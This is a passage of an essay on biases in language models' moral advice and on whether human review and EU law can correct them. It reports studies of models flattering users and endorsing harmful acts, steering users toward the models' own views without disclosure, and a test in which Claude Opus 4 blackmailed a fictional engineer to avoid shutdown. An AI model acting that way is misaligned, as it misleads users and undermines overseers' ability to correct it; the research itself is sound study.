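When a model answers "yes", it writes a particular word, often picks the option printed first, and gives a favourable verdict. Any of these could make the model more or less likely to choose that answer. Huang separated them by swapping the order of the options, switching the question between "approve" and "oppose", and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Each effect gets a score between −1 and +1, where 0 means no effect.

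Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest overall lean, at −0.91. A model would get that score if, for example, it endorsed an action in 4% of replies when "yes" meant endorsing it and in 95% when "no" did. Of the −0.91, −0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards the option printed last. With neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall lean of only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual test of asking both ways, but under neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the favourable verdict. More reasoning reduced that pull to +0.22.

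A tendency that depends so heavily on the word "no" may matter little to someone who asks for advice in ordinary language. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The models chose a course of action in 97.5% of the replies, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options fairly closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. The risk is greater when software requires a yes or no answer, as a tool that screens ethics complaints might.

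Older models showed a similar bias toward "no" outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Omission bias is harder to dismiss as an effect of format, though the largest test of it doesn't fully rule out that explanation. *OMIT the Action* describes a badly injured deer and a friend who could kill it to end its suffering. In one version, the friend will act only if you say so, and the model must decide whether you should. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether you should stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, and *OMIT the Action* counts that pair of answers as omission bias.

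Across 218 such pairs, the rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family; for example, the rate was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. But inaction is always the "no" answer in this design, so a model that merely tends to answer "no" would look strongly biased towards inaction. The scenarios were also chosen because moral theories disagree about them. The eight models averaged about 30% on these scenarios and about 12% on a random sample of those left out.

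Nor does every model lean towards inaction in every dilemma. In Himmelreich's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models usually chose to pull the trolley lever.

### Keeping things as they are

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for a related lean in policy advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the staffer says the pause is already policy and asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

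The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They gave each one to six chatbots with every size of trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 replies. The chatbots backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, and differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so switching to a competitor would not have helped the staffer much.

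ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. This figure is larger than a doubling because odds divide the number of recommendations for a plan by the number against it, so they grow faster than percentages.

Requests for recipes and advice on home heating showed no strong sign of the lean. In the turbine example, both answers amount to "no, don't change anything", so the experiment may partly reflect the habit that Cheung and colleagues found. The difference is that the staffer was asking about a rule for everyone else. A lean like this in policy advice would favour whichever side won the previous policy debate.

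### Siding with the person who asks

The direction in which a model's answers lean can also depend on the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, tell people that what they did or plan to do is fine.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was higher by 48%. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The headline finding, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of these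 three results. If so, the 49% is a gap in percentage points, because the forum's rate for the Reddit posts was 0% and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

The Decoder quotes one of the exchanges. Someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular reply on Reddit pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o answered "No" and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

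These rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which left only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for a typical model. When models gave a clear judgement, they were much too kind by human standards, but the rates don't show how often a user would get such a judgement.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be flattering or critical. The table shows how much the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones, changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale.

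| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these effects. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

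People rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Some called a model "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views. A developer who trains on users' ratings, or tracks which version people return to, will therefore tend to keep the flattering one.

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point for willingness to repair a relationship. The design had no neutral reply, because people in trials tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and the data can't separate the two. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a model that persuaded them to apologise anyway would not have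 helped them. Cheng and colleagues note that their participants were all in the United States and that Reddit's verdicts reflect one community's norms, although judgements from paid online workers gave similar results.

Published responses have qualified the paper's findings more than rebutted them. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published later in *Science*, where the paper appeared, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and treats the conflict they reveal as central to how developers train models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used five kinds of reply instead of two, from critical to extremely flattering. On one measure, users gave the highest ratings to replies that supported the user while still weighing the other side, and ratings fell once the replies became sycophantic. If this result holds up, developers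 have more room to reduce flattery than a choice between praise and blame suggests.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), even an assistant with no instructions about its personality agreed with users between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time.

### When the model has a side of its own

Models agree with users too readily, yet they also push their own opinions on them. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. They first forced each model to choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and asked for help with the same question.

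Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the tested model had chosen. Suppose a model's reply scores +3 when the user agrees with it and +1 when the user disagrees. The average, +2, measures how strongly the replies favor the model's own side. Half the difference, 1, measures how far they shift toward the user's side. A model that always sided with the user as strongly as possible would score 0 on the first measure and 4 on the second.

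All six models could argue either side on request while showing almost no trace of their own position. When a user wanted help thinking a question through, their replies leaned towards their own side, more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok 4.6 in 1% and Muse Glimmer in none.

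Criticism of the user's plan can be useful, and the flattering replies in the Reddit cases lacked it. A manager who leans towards silence needs to hear the case for reporting, but is likely to assume that stronger criticism means a stronger case, when it partly depends on which model is replying. Pradhan and colleagues define a model's side by a handful of forced choices, and those choices can change with the wording. They also used only one English template for each kind of request, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

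These results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues. The Reddit posts and advice requests in that work were mostly about something the user had done or wanted to do, so the pleasant answer was approval. In the other experiment, users said which way they leaned on a question with two respectable sides, where a model can disagree without telling them they behaved badly.

### Politics, culture and language

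On public policy, the six models responded to the user's politics in very different ways. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user's initial position, while Grok argued for its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer each gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

A model's replies can seem politically neutral even when its internal activations favor one side. Ministral followed users almost perfectly, yet Pradhan and colleagues could predict from its activations which side it would take with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for the baseline. In two of the three models whose internals they could access, shifting those activations against the model's own side reversed the advice. These results show how much of a model's lean reaches the user, and that this varies by developer,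 but not whether the models lean left or right.

On climate policy, chatbots stressed the responsibilities of governments and played down those of businesses and investors, according to research reported in The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. The chatbots also favoured Western scientific perspectives and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge.

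PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* notes that most of the text models learn from comes from Western societies, so a Western lean would not be surprising. Researchers can miss this lean if the standards they use share it. For example, if American raters, an American forum and an American-made model all share an assumption about what adult children owe their parents, comparing them will show no bias on that question.

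Models' moral answers can depend on who is affected by a choice. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people who differed in protected attributes. Every model favoured some groups over others, but the favoured groups varied with the model and with whether the choice was about protecting people or harming them. Open-weight models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than closed models did.

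The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave reasoning problems in English, Hebrew and Russian to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to 507 people. The models did better than people on a problem that required applying a rule. On problems that tempt people to rely on whatever comes easily to mind, the models made human-like mistakes, at rates that varied with the language. This is only a reason to suspect that a manager who asks for moral advice in Russian might get a different answer, because the problems in the study were not moral questions.

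Elmahjub and colleagues tested whether models state the rulings of Islamic law correctly. Detecting a religious lean takes a different kind of test, because a model could state every ruling correctly and still start from secular ethics whenever a user doesn't mention a faith. One such test would put the same dilemma to a model with and without a sentence about the user's religion. But a change in the answer wouldn't prove bias, because a devout user may want advice that fits their tradition. Different answers in different languages wouldn't prove bias either, because the language of a question is a clue to which laws and family obligations apply. An employee in Cairo, for example, has different ones to consider from an employee in Chicago.

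### When is a lean a reasonable default?

A lean in a model's answers is a bias only if the moral facts of the case don't justify it. For example, an adviser who has heard only one side of a story from a stranger has good reason to be cautious about drastic action.

In the expenses case, let p be the probability that the colleague really did commit fraud, given what the manager has written. Suppose that reporting an innocent man would do harm W and that staying silent about a guilty one would do harm S. Looking only at these harms, reporting is better when

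p × S > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W/(W + S)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the manager should report only when p is above 80%. A model that estimates p at 70% and recommends waiting is leaning towards inaction for a good reason. If the manager then finds forged receipts and p rises to 95%, a model that still recommends waiting is biased, at least on these assumptions, because its advice no longer depends on the facts that justified caution.

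A preference for inaction can also be a moral principle. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who believes this could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend who had decided on it. *OMIT the Action* would count those answers as omission bias, so its rates include some defensible answers.

There are also reasons to favor the status quo. People plan around existing rules, and the side effects of a long-running policy have had time to appear. These reasons might justify part of the gap between 70% and 34%. They would be more convincing if the chatbot gave them, because the staffer could then check whether anyone had relied on the turbine pause.

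The lean towards "no" has no similar defence. It pushes models towards staying on the call under one wording of the question and towards leaving it under the other, so no fact about the roommate could justify it. Flattery is nearly as hard to defend. It can be kind to tell people that their feelings are understandable, and a grieving user may need little else, but that doesn't justify telling people that they acted well when they didn't.

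The models' altruism is harder to judge. Cheung and colleagues found that the models recommended self-sacrifice more than people chose it, though people's choices are not the standard of morality, and perhaps people should save more water during a drought. But the user bears the burden of following the advice. If the drought will be just as bad whatever one household does, a chatbot that always recommends sacrifice imposes a demanding moral view on users who never chose it.

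A lean is easier to accept when the user can see it. The manager can make allowances for the model's caution if the reply includes "I tend to be cautious about accusations when I have heard only one side". Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their own position is shaping the advice, though they accept that disclosure wouldn't cancel the position's influence.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that developers should not remove every human-like bias they can find. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two figures describe the same odds. This is a textbook error, but a doctor may choose the hopeful wording because of what the alternatives are, and a patient who responds to it is then using real information. A mental shortcut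 can help in some situations and hurt in others, so a developer who removes it everywhere will make some decisions worse.

They add that a model without a given bias still isn't neutral. If a self-driving car can swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of three, always swerving and never swerving are both moral positions. Correcting the omission bias means deciding how often the car should swerve, which is what people disagreed about in the first place. This argument is weaker for the bias towards "no", because a model's answers can stop depending on the wording without anyone settling the dilemma, though the model might still consistently tell people to stay on the call.

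In *OMIT the Action*, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias among the eight models, at 6.3% compared with 11.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. But in another 22.7% of cases, Gemini made the opposite mistake and recommended acting in both versions, for instance by having the friend kill the deer in one and stopping the friend in the other. Llama did this in only 4.6% of cases. As a result, Llama favoured the same outcome in both versions 84.4% of the time and Gemini only 71.0%. The prompts tested as remedies sometimes reduced the bias towards inaction but increased the bias towards action.

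Biases can also counteract each other. Suppose the manager dislikes the colleague and wants permission to report him. A flattering model would be inclined to give it, but a bias towards inaction would make the model less likely to do so. If a developer removed only the bias towards inaction, the model would score better on a test of omission bias but would also be more willing to help the manager act on a grudge.

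## How is human correction supposed to contain these errors?

A developer who removes one bias may expose or create another, so some bad answers will still reach people like the manager. The usual reply is that people can correct these answers in training, review or use.

### The case for keeping people in charge

The best argument for human correction is that the manager knows things the model doesn't, and it holds even if people are no wiser than models. The model has only the few sentences the manager typed. The manager also knows whether the colleague has lied before, how the finance director treats people who own up, and how the colleague looked when someone mentioned the receipts. Models often overlook relevant features or fail to ask for missing information, and a person who knows the situation can correct both faults. A second language model reviewing the answer would have the same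 few sentences as the first.

The manager also has to answer for the decision. The colleague can demand reasons, dispute them and appeal to someone more senior, which gives the manager a motive to check the advice. According to *Better Together*, an article on fairness and European AI law, the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled in landmark cases that meaningful human intervention contributed to the fairness of automated decisions.

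People can also revise their principles. A manager who has always believed in reporting every fraud may decide after this case that the rule is too simple, and treat the next case differently. A model may concede a point during a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so it usually returns to its old position with the next user.

The manager can also reject the chatbot's advice, close the chat, ask a friend or wait a week. This matters most when a bias pushes every answer the same way. If a chatbot tends to recommend silence in 10,000 similar cases, the decisions are still made by 10,000 managers with different temperaments and information. They are unlikely to all make the same mistake unless they simply do as it recommends.

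### Reasoning with a machine and staying in charge

Philosophers have a detailed account of how someone can learn from arguments and still decide for themselves. John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person who uses it revises their judgements about cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two agree.

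The method starts from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. They should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and not in a position to gain or lose from the result. Suppose the manager calmly judges that it would be wrong to get the colleague fired while his child is ill, but also accepts the principle that managers must report all fraud. The manager has to revise either the judgement or the principle. The manager might amend the principle to "report fraud unless the person had a desperate need and repays the money", and test it on a colleague who stole to pay off a violent moneylender. If leniency seems wrong there, the manager has to amend the principle again, find a relevant difference between the two cases, or accept that leniency was right after all.

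In a narrow reflective equilibrium, people only make the opinions they already have consistent. Rawls and Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method, preferred a wide one, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The manager might look for evidence on whether leniency encourages fraud. Any belief can be revised, and Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points".

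A language model could be very useful here because the method, in its ideal form, requires people to consider every plausible principle and relevant argument, which nobody can do. A model can produce a dozen principles, counterexamples and objections in a minute. The manager would still be in charge, because an argument affects the equilibrium only once the person deliberating accepts it.

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes software on this model. In its example, someone wants to negotiate fairly with a software agent's help. Fairness might mean sharing in proportion to what each side put in, sharing equally, or giving more to whoever needs more. The agent can calculate and report measures of fairness. Either the person or the agent can object that something looks wrong, and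 they discuss what to change. The person makes the final decision, and the system logs the reasoning. Jonker and colleagues hope such an agent could also point out its user's moral blind spots.

The model's contribution can also undermine the method. Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements they are meant to back up, because otherwise the reasoning is circular. A chat can become circular in a similar way if the model suggests the judgement, then a principle that fits it, and then the evidence for the principle. Their agreement shows only that the model is consistent with itself. A flattering model causes the opposite problem, since it will find a respectable principle for whatever the manager already wanted to do. The manager would then reach a narrow equilibrium and might well mistake it for a wide one. Writing down a verdict and the main reason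 for it before opening the chat would help with the first problem but not the second.

As a model of correction, reflective equilibrium describes how users can keep control of their moral reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reason well, even when they apply it honestly. Critics such as Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that it may only make a person's prejudices consistent. Its defenders reply that background theories can expose a prejudice, which is true if the person looks for the right theories and is willing to be persuaded by them. Two careful people can also reach different equilibria.

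### Does training a model follow the same method?

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers have arrived at something like reflective equilibrium without setting out to. Alignment here means training a model to behave in line with human values. The main correspondences are these:

| Reflective equilibrium | Closest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
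| Unfiltered moral reactions | Pre-training text, with all its contradictions |
| Considered judgements | Sample answers and raters' choices between answers |
| Moral principles | The patterns of behaviour that the model learns |
| Background theories | The developer's constitution, ethical theories, law and science |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of feedback, testing and retraining |

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, plays the role that counterexamples play in philosophy. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in simulated tests to avoid being shut down. The model had seemed well behaved under ordinary prompts, so the tests exposed a conflict between its stated principles and its conduct, which developers could use to revise the training.

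Brophy concludes from the comparison that judging a model only by whether its answers match human opinion tells us little about whether those answers are justified. If a developer filters out hasty judgements, looks for conflicts and revises its principles when they fail, that process gives people some reason to trust the result. Brophy therefore wants oversight to cover how companies train models as well as what the models produce.

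The weak point of mutual adjustment is that it requires developers to revise the constitution as well as the model. When raters' judgements conflict with a principle, a developer following Rawls would sometimes rewrite the principle. Brophy notes that constitutions may in practice be fixed, in which case only the model changes. He also grants that the designers, rather than the model, do the reflecting, and that companies may care more about avoiding scandal than about whether their moral views are justified.

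Brophy's mapping also lists constitutional principles among the moral principles and constitutions among the background theories. One document can't serve as both, because background theories are supposed to provide an independent check on the principles. It is also doubtful that raters' choices count as considered judgements. A tired rater who dislikes one answer's tone contributes a choice that looks the same in the data as a carefully reasoned one. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing developers what they would need to do than for justifying the models they already have.

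### What a corrector needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. By that standard, a person in the process who never improves an outcome adds nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

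A person who is going to correct a model's moral advice needs at least five things:

| Condition | How the manager might lack it |
|---|---|
| A chance to see the error | One reply can't reveal a bias that runs through thousands |
| A judgement independent of the model's | The manager had no opinion until the reply supplied one |
| Competence | The manager doesn't know how to read a code of conduct or spot a bad inference |
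| Time | The invented section 4.2 set a deadline of five working days |
| Authority to overrule | The company expects staff to follow the software's recommendation |

Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. An excellent employment lawyer who sees the reply a week after the manager has acted can't correct it. A sixth condition is wanting to get the answer right, which was part of Rawls's account of considered judgement. A manager with a grudge could meet the other five and still approve bad advice because it's what they wanted to hear.

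The people who might correct a model also tend to lack different things. The user knows the situation and can ignore the reply, but may have no relevant training. A hospital ethics committee has the training but may see only a summary of the case, perhaps one a model wrote. Raters can influence every future answer but have never met the colleague. Jonker and colleagues add that someone monitoring an automated system may face too much information at once, or may lose concentration because cases that need moral thought are so rare.

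### When does review do more good than harm?

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. They miss flawed answers, and they "correct" sound ones. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are flawed, d the share of those that the reviewer detects and fixes, and f the share of sound answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the share of flawed answers is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than e only if

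e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, a reviewer who catches 60% of the flawed ones fixes 60 and leaves 40. If the same reviewer also wrongly changes 10% of the 900 sound answers, that adds 90 flawed ones. After review, 130 answers are flawed, so the company would have done better to publish them all without review. With the same catch rate, review would reduce the number of flawed answers only if the reviewer wrongly changed fewer than about 6.7% of the sound ones.

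The result depends heavily on how good the model is. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the model.

| Flawed answers per 1,000 before review | Fixed | Newly spoiled | Flawed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 60 | 220 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 103 |

At these rates, review helps only when more than about one in seven answers is flawed. A reviewer who improved a poor model's answers can therefore make a better model's answers worse, even if their skill hasn't changed.

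The sum rests on several assumptions, and relaxing them can make review look better or worse. It assumes that every detected flaw gets a good repair. If half the repairs fail, the total rises from 130 to 160. It also assumes that every needless change makes a sound answer flawed, which is too harsh for moral advice, because a reviewer may replace one reasonable verdict with another. If half of the 90 needless changes are harmless, only 85 flawed answers remain and review is worthwhile. Finally, it counts all errors equally. If the errors the reviewer catches are more than one and a half times as bad as those the reviewer introduces, review does more good than harm even though the total rises to 130.

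A reviewer can also choose how readily to intervene. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. On the standard version of the theory, the reviewer in the example could cut false alarms from 10% to 2% by intervening only in clear cases, but would then catch about 30% of the flawed answers instead of 60%. That would leave 70 flawed answers and add 18, for a total of 88. No other threshold does much better for a reviewer of this skill. Intervening less readily would therefore make the review slightly useful instead of harmful, though most of the flawed answers would still get through.

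### When the reviewer shares the model's mistakes

People find it harder to notice errors they would have made themselves, but we have so far assumed that the reviewer catches every kind of flaw equally well.

Suppose a more careful reviewer catches 60% of all flaws and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then 40 flaws remain and 45 new ones appear, so the total falls from 100 to 85. Now suppose that half of the 100 flawed answers come from a bias the reviewer shares, such as a readiness to excuse the person telling the story, and that the reviewer catches only 20% of those. The reviewer then catches 10 of the shared errors and 30 of the other 50, which leaves 60 flaws. Adding the 45 new ones brings the total to 105, so review is harmful again.

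The mistakes the reviewer misses are also more one-sided. The shared bias caused half of the original flaws but two-thirds of the missed ones (40 out of 60). The company may not find this out, because the obvious way to test a reviewer is to plant invented sources and false facts among the answers. A reviewer who catches 90% of those may catch very few verdicts that rest on an assumption everybody in the office takes for granted.

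Reviewers of a model's moral advice are likely to share some of its errors. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming their own may come to agree with it. Preference training rewards answers that appeal to raters, so the flaws that remain are likely to be ones that people find appealing. A second language model used as a reviewer may have learned from much of the same text.

Adding a second reviewer helps if the two reviewers think differently. If each has the original rates of 60% and 10%, and they change an answer only when both independently object, they would both catch 36 of the 100 flaws and both object to only 9 sound answers. That leaves 73 flawed answers instead of 130. If they always object to the same answers, the total is 130 again. An organisation may therefore gain very little by adding a reviewer from the same department who has the same training and sees the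 first reviewer's notes.

### Recognising a better moral judge

The arithmetic assumes that somebody can tell which answers are flawed. That is easy when the flaw is an invented rule like section 4.2. To spot a flawed verdict, the reviewer must judge the case better than the model does, and whoever appoints the reviewer must be able to recognise a better judge, though they may not be one themselves.

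In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the general problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has a motive to mislead, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thought the track record might be the best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens.

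Users can't check moral advice against events the way they can check a predicted eclipse. The manager may learn that reporting the colleague led to his dismissal, but that doesn't settle whether reporting him was right. A good argument is weak evidence too, because language models can produce a polished rationale for almost any verdict. Goldman pointed out that agreement among human experts counts for little if they got their opinions from the same source, and the same is true of chatbots. Motives are easier to assess, since users know that a company profits when they come back.

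A reviewer with philosophical credentials is likely to spot a misstated theory, but may not be better than others at judging whether to report a colleague. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that the public is a better source of judgements about cases than philosophers are, because philosophers' judgements are more likely to reflect principles they are already committed to. This claim is about where moral reasoning should begin, so it doesn't imply that a majority vote should decide the conclusion.

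In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to take someone else's word on a purely moral question. Few people mind if a manager relies on an accountant to say how much money is missing. It seems stranger for a manager who knows all the facts to believe, solely on someone else's word, that reporting a colleague is wrong. One possible explanation is that people have no independent way to check a moral adviser's reliability. The manager could test the adviser on questions whose answers seem obvious, but that test rewards agreement with the manager, so a wiser adviser's disagreement would look just like a mistake.

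Everyone who reviews moral advice faces the same difficulty. A reviewer who disagrees with a model's verdict may have found an error or may be making one. An organisation therefore can't measure d and f directly on contested questions, and a log of 150 changed answers is equally compatible with excellent and terrible review.

Alison Hills raised a different objection in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Even if the adviser is reliable, people who defer to it may know what to do without understanding why. Someone who understands a moral verdict can explain it in their own words and apply the same reasons to a new case. The manager who reports the colleague because the chatbot recommended it can't do either. For Hills, acting well also involves responding to the reasons that make the action right, which is similar to the moral competence researchers demand of models.

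Hills's argument strengthens the case for involving people, but it implies that they should do more than veto bad replies. But the colleague has more at stake in a good decision than in the manager's moral development, and a manager who is angry, or who knows that they always side with friends, might do better to defer to someone steadier. Hills gives the manager good reason to try to understand the advice, though she doesn't show that a manager who fails to understand it should ignore it.

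A reviewer can still check a reply's facts and reasoning and test whether its verdict is stable. But when a reply passes those checks, the reviewer can only compare its verdict with their own judgement.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" it. These provisions cover some of the conditions for correction, especially authority. Article 26 covers competence by requiring organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary skills.

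Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first cognitive bias explicitly mentioned in any EU law.

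Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the provider's duty to make awareness of automation bias possible will achieve much. It binds only the provider, but over-reliance happens in the deployer's offices, where motivation and the organisation of work also contribute to it. An overseer can also be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Enforcement would be difficult as well, because a regulator would often need to know the correct decision to prove that an overseer relied too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think the correct decision will be hard or impossible to establish in many cases, such as ethical dilemmas.

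Article 14 requires a second reviewer in only one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The example of the two reviewers showed why it matters that they confirm it separately.

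None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to take effect in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure their employees' AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it.

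One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give companies a better idea of what effective oversight involves.

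### Does the law cover an ordinary chatbot?

Whether a system is high-risk depends on a list of uses, so giving moral advice doesn't by itself put a system in that category. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. A tool that a company bought to recommend which employees to dismiss for false expense claims would probably qualify, since the list covers the management of workers. The company couldn't avoid the rules by having a person approve each recommendation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

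A general chatbot is harder to classify, because people can use it for almost anything. Under the Act, classification depends on the system's "intended purpose". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. On this reading, many general chatbots could fall under Article 14 from December 2027.

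The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the opposite argument, that users decide what to do with a tool such as ChatGPT, so they, not the provider, define its intended purpose. The Act's definition counts against this, because it refers to the use that the provider intends. But the guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The position is clearer for a company that adapts a general chatbot for a high-risk use, such as selecting employees for dismissal, because the company can then take on the provider's obligations.

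Even the broad reading would do little for most people who ask chatbots for moral advice, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. If the manager consults a chatbot at work, the employer may be a deployer with a duty to assign competent oversight, provided the system is high-risk. No organisation has that duty when the manager asks the same chatbot at home whether to forgive a parent. The rules that clearly cover ordinary chatbots are the Act's transparency duties, which *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes as a response to the risk of impersonation or deceit. They entitle users to know that the adviser is a machine, but users must still judge the advice themselves.

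## Are the people doing the correcting better moral judges than the model?

The law leaves most users to judge a chatbot's moral advice for themselves. Anyone can look up section 4.2. But a manager who changes "report him" to "keep quiet" improves the advice only if the manager's judgment of the case is better than the chatbot's, and some research suggests that people shouldn't assume it is.

### People often prefer the model's advice

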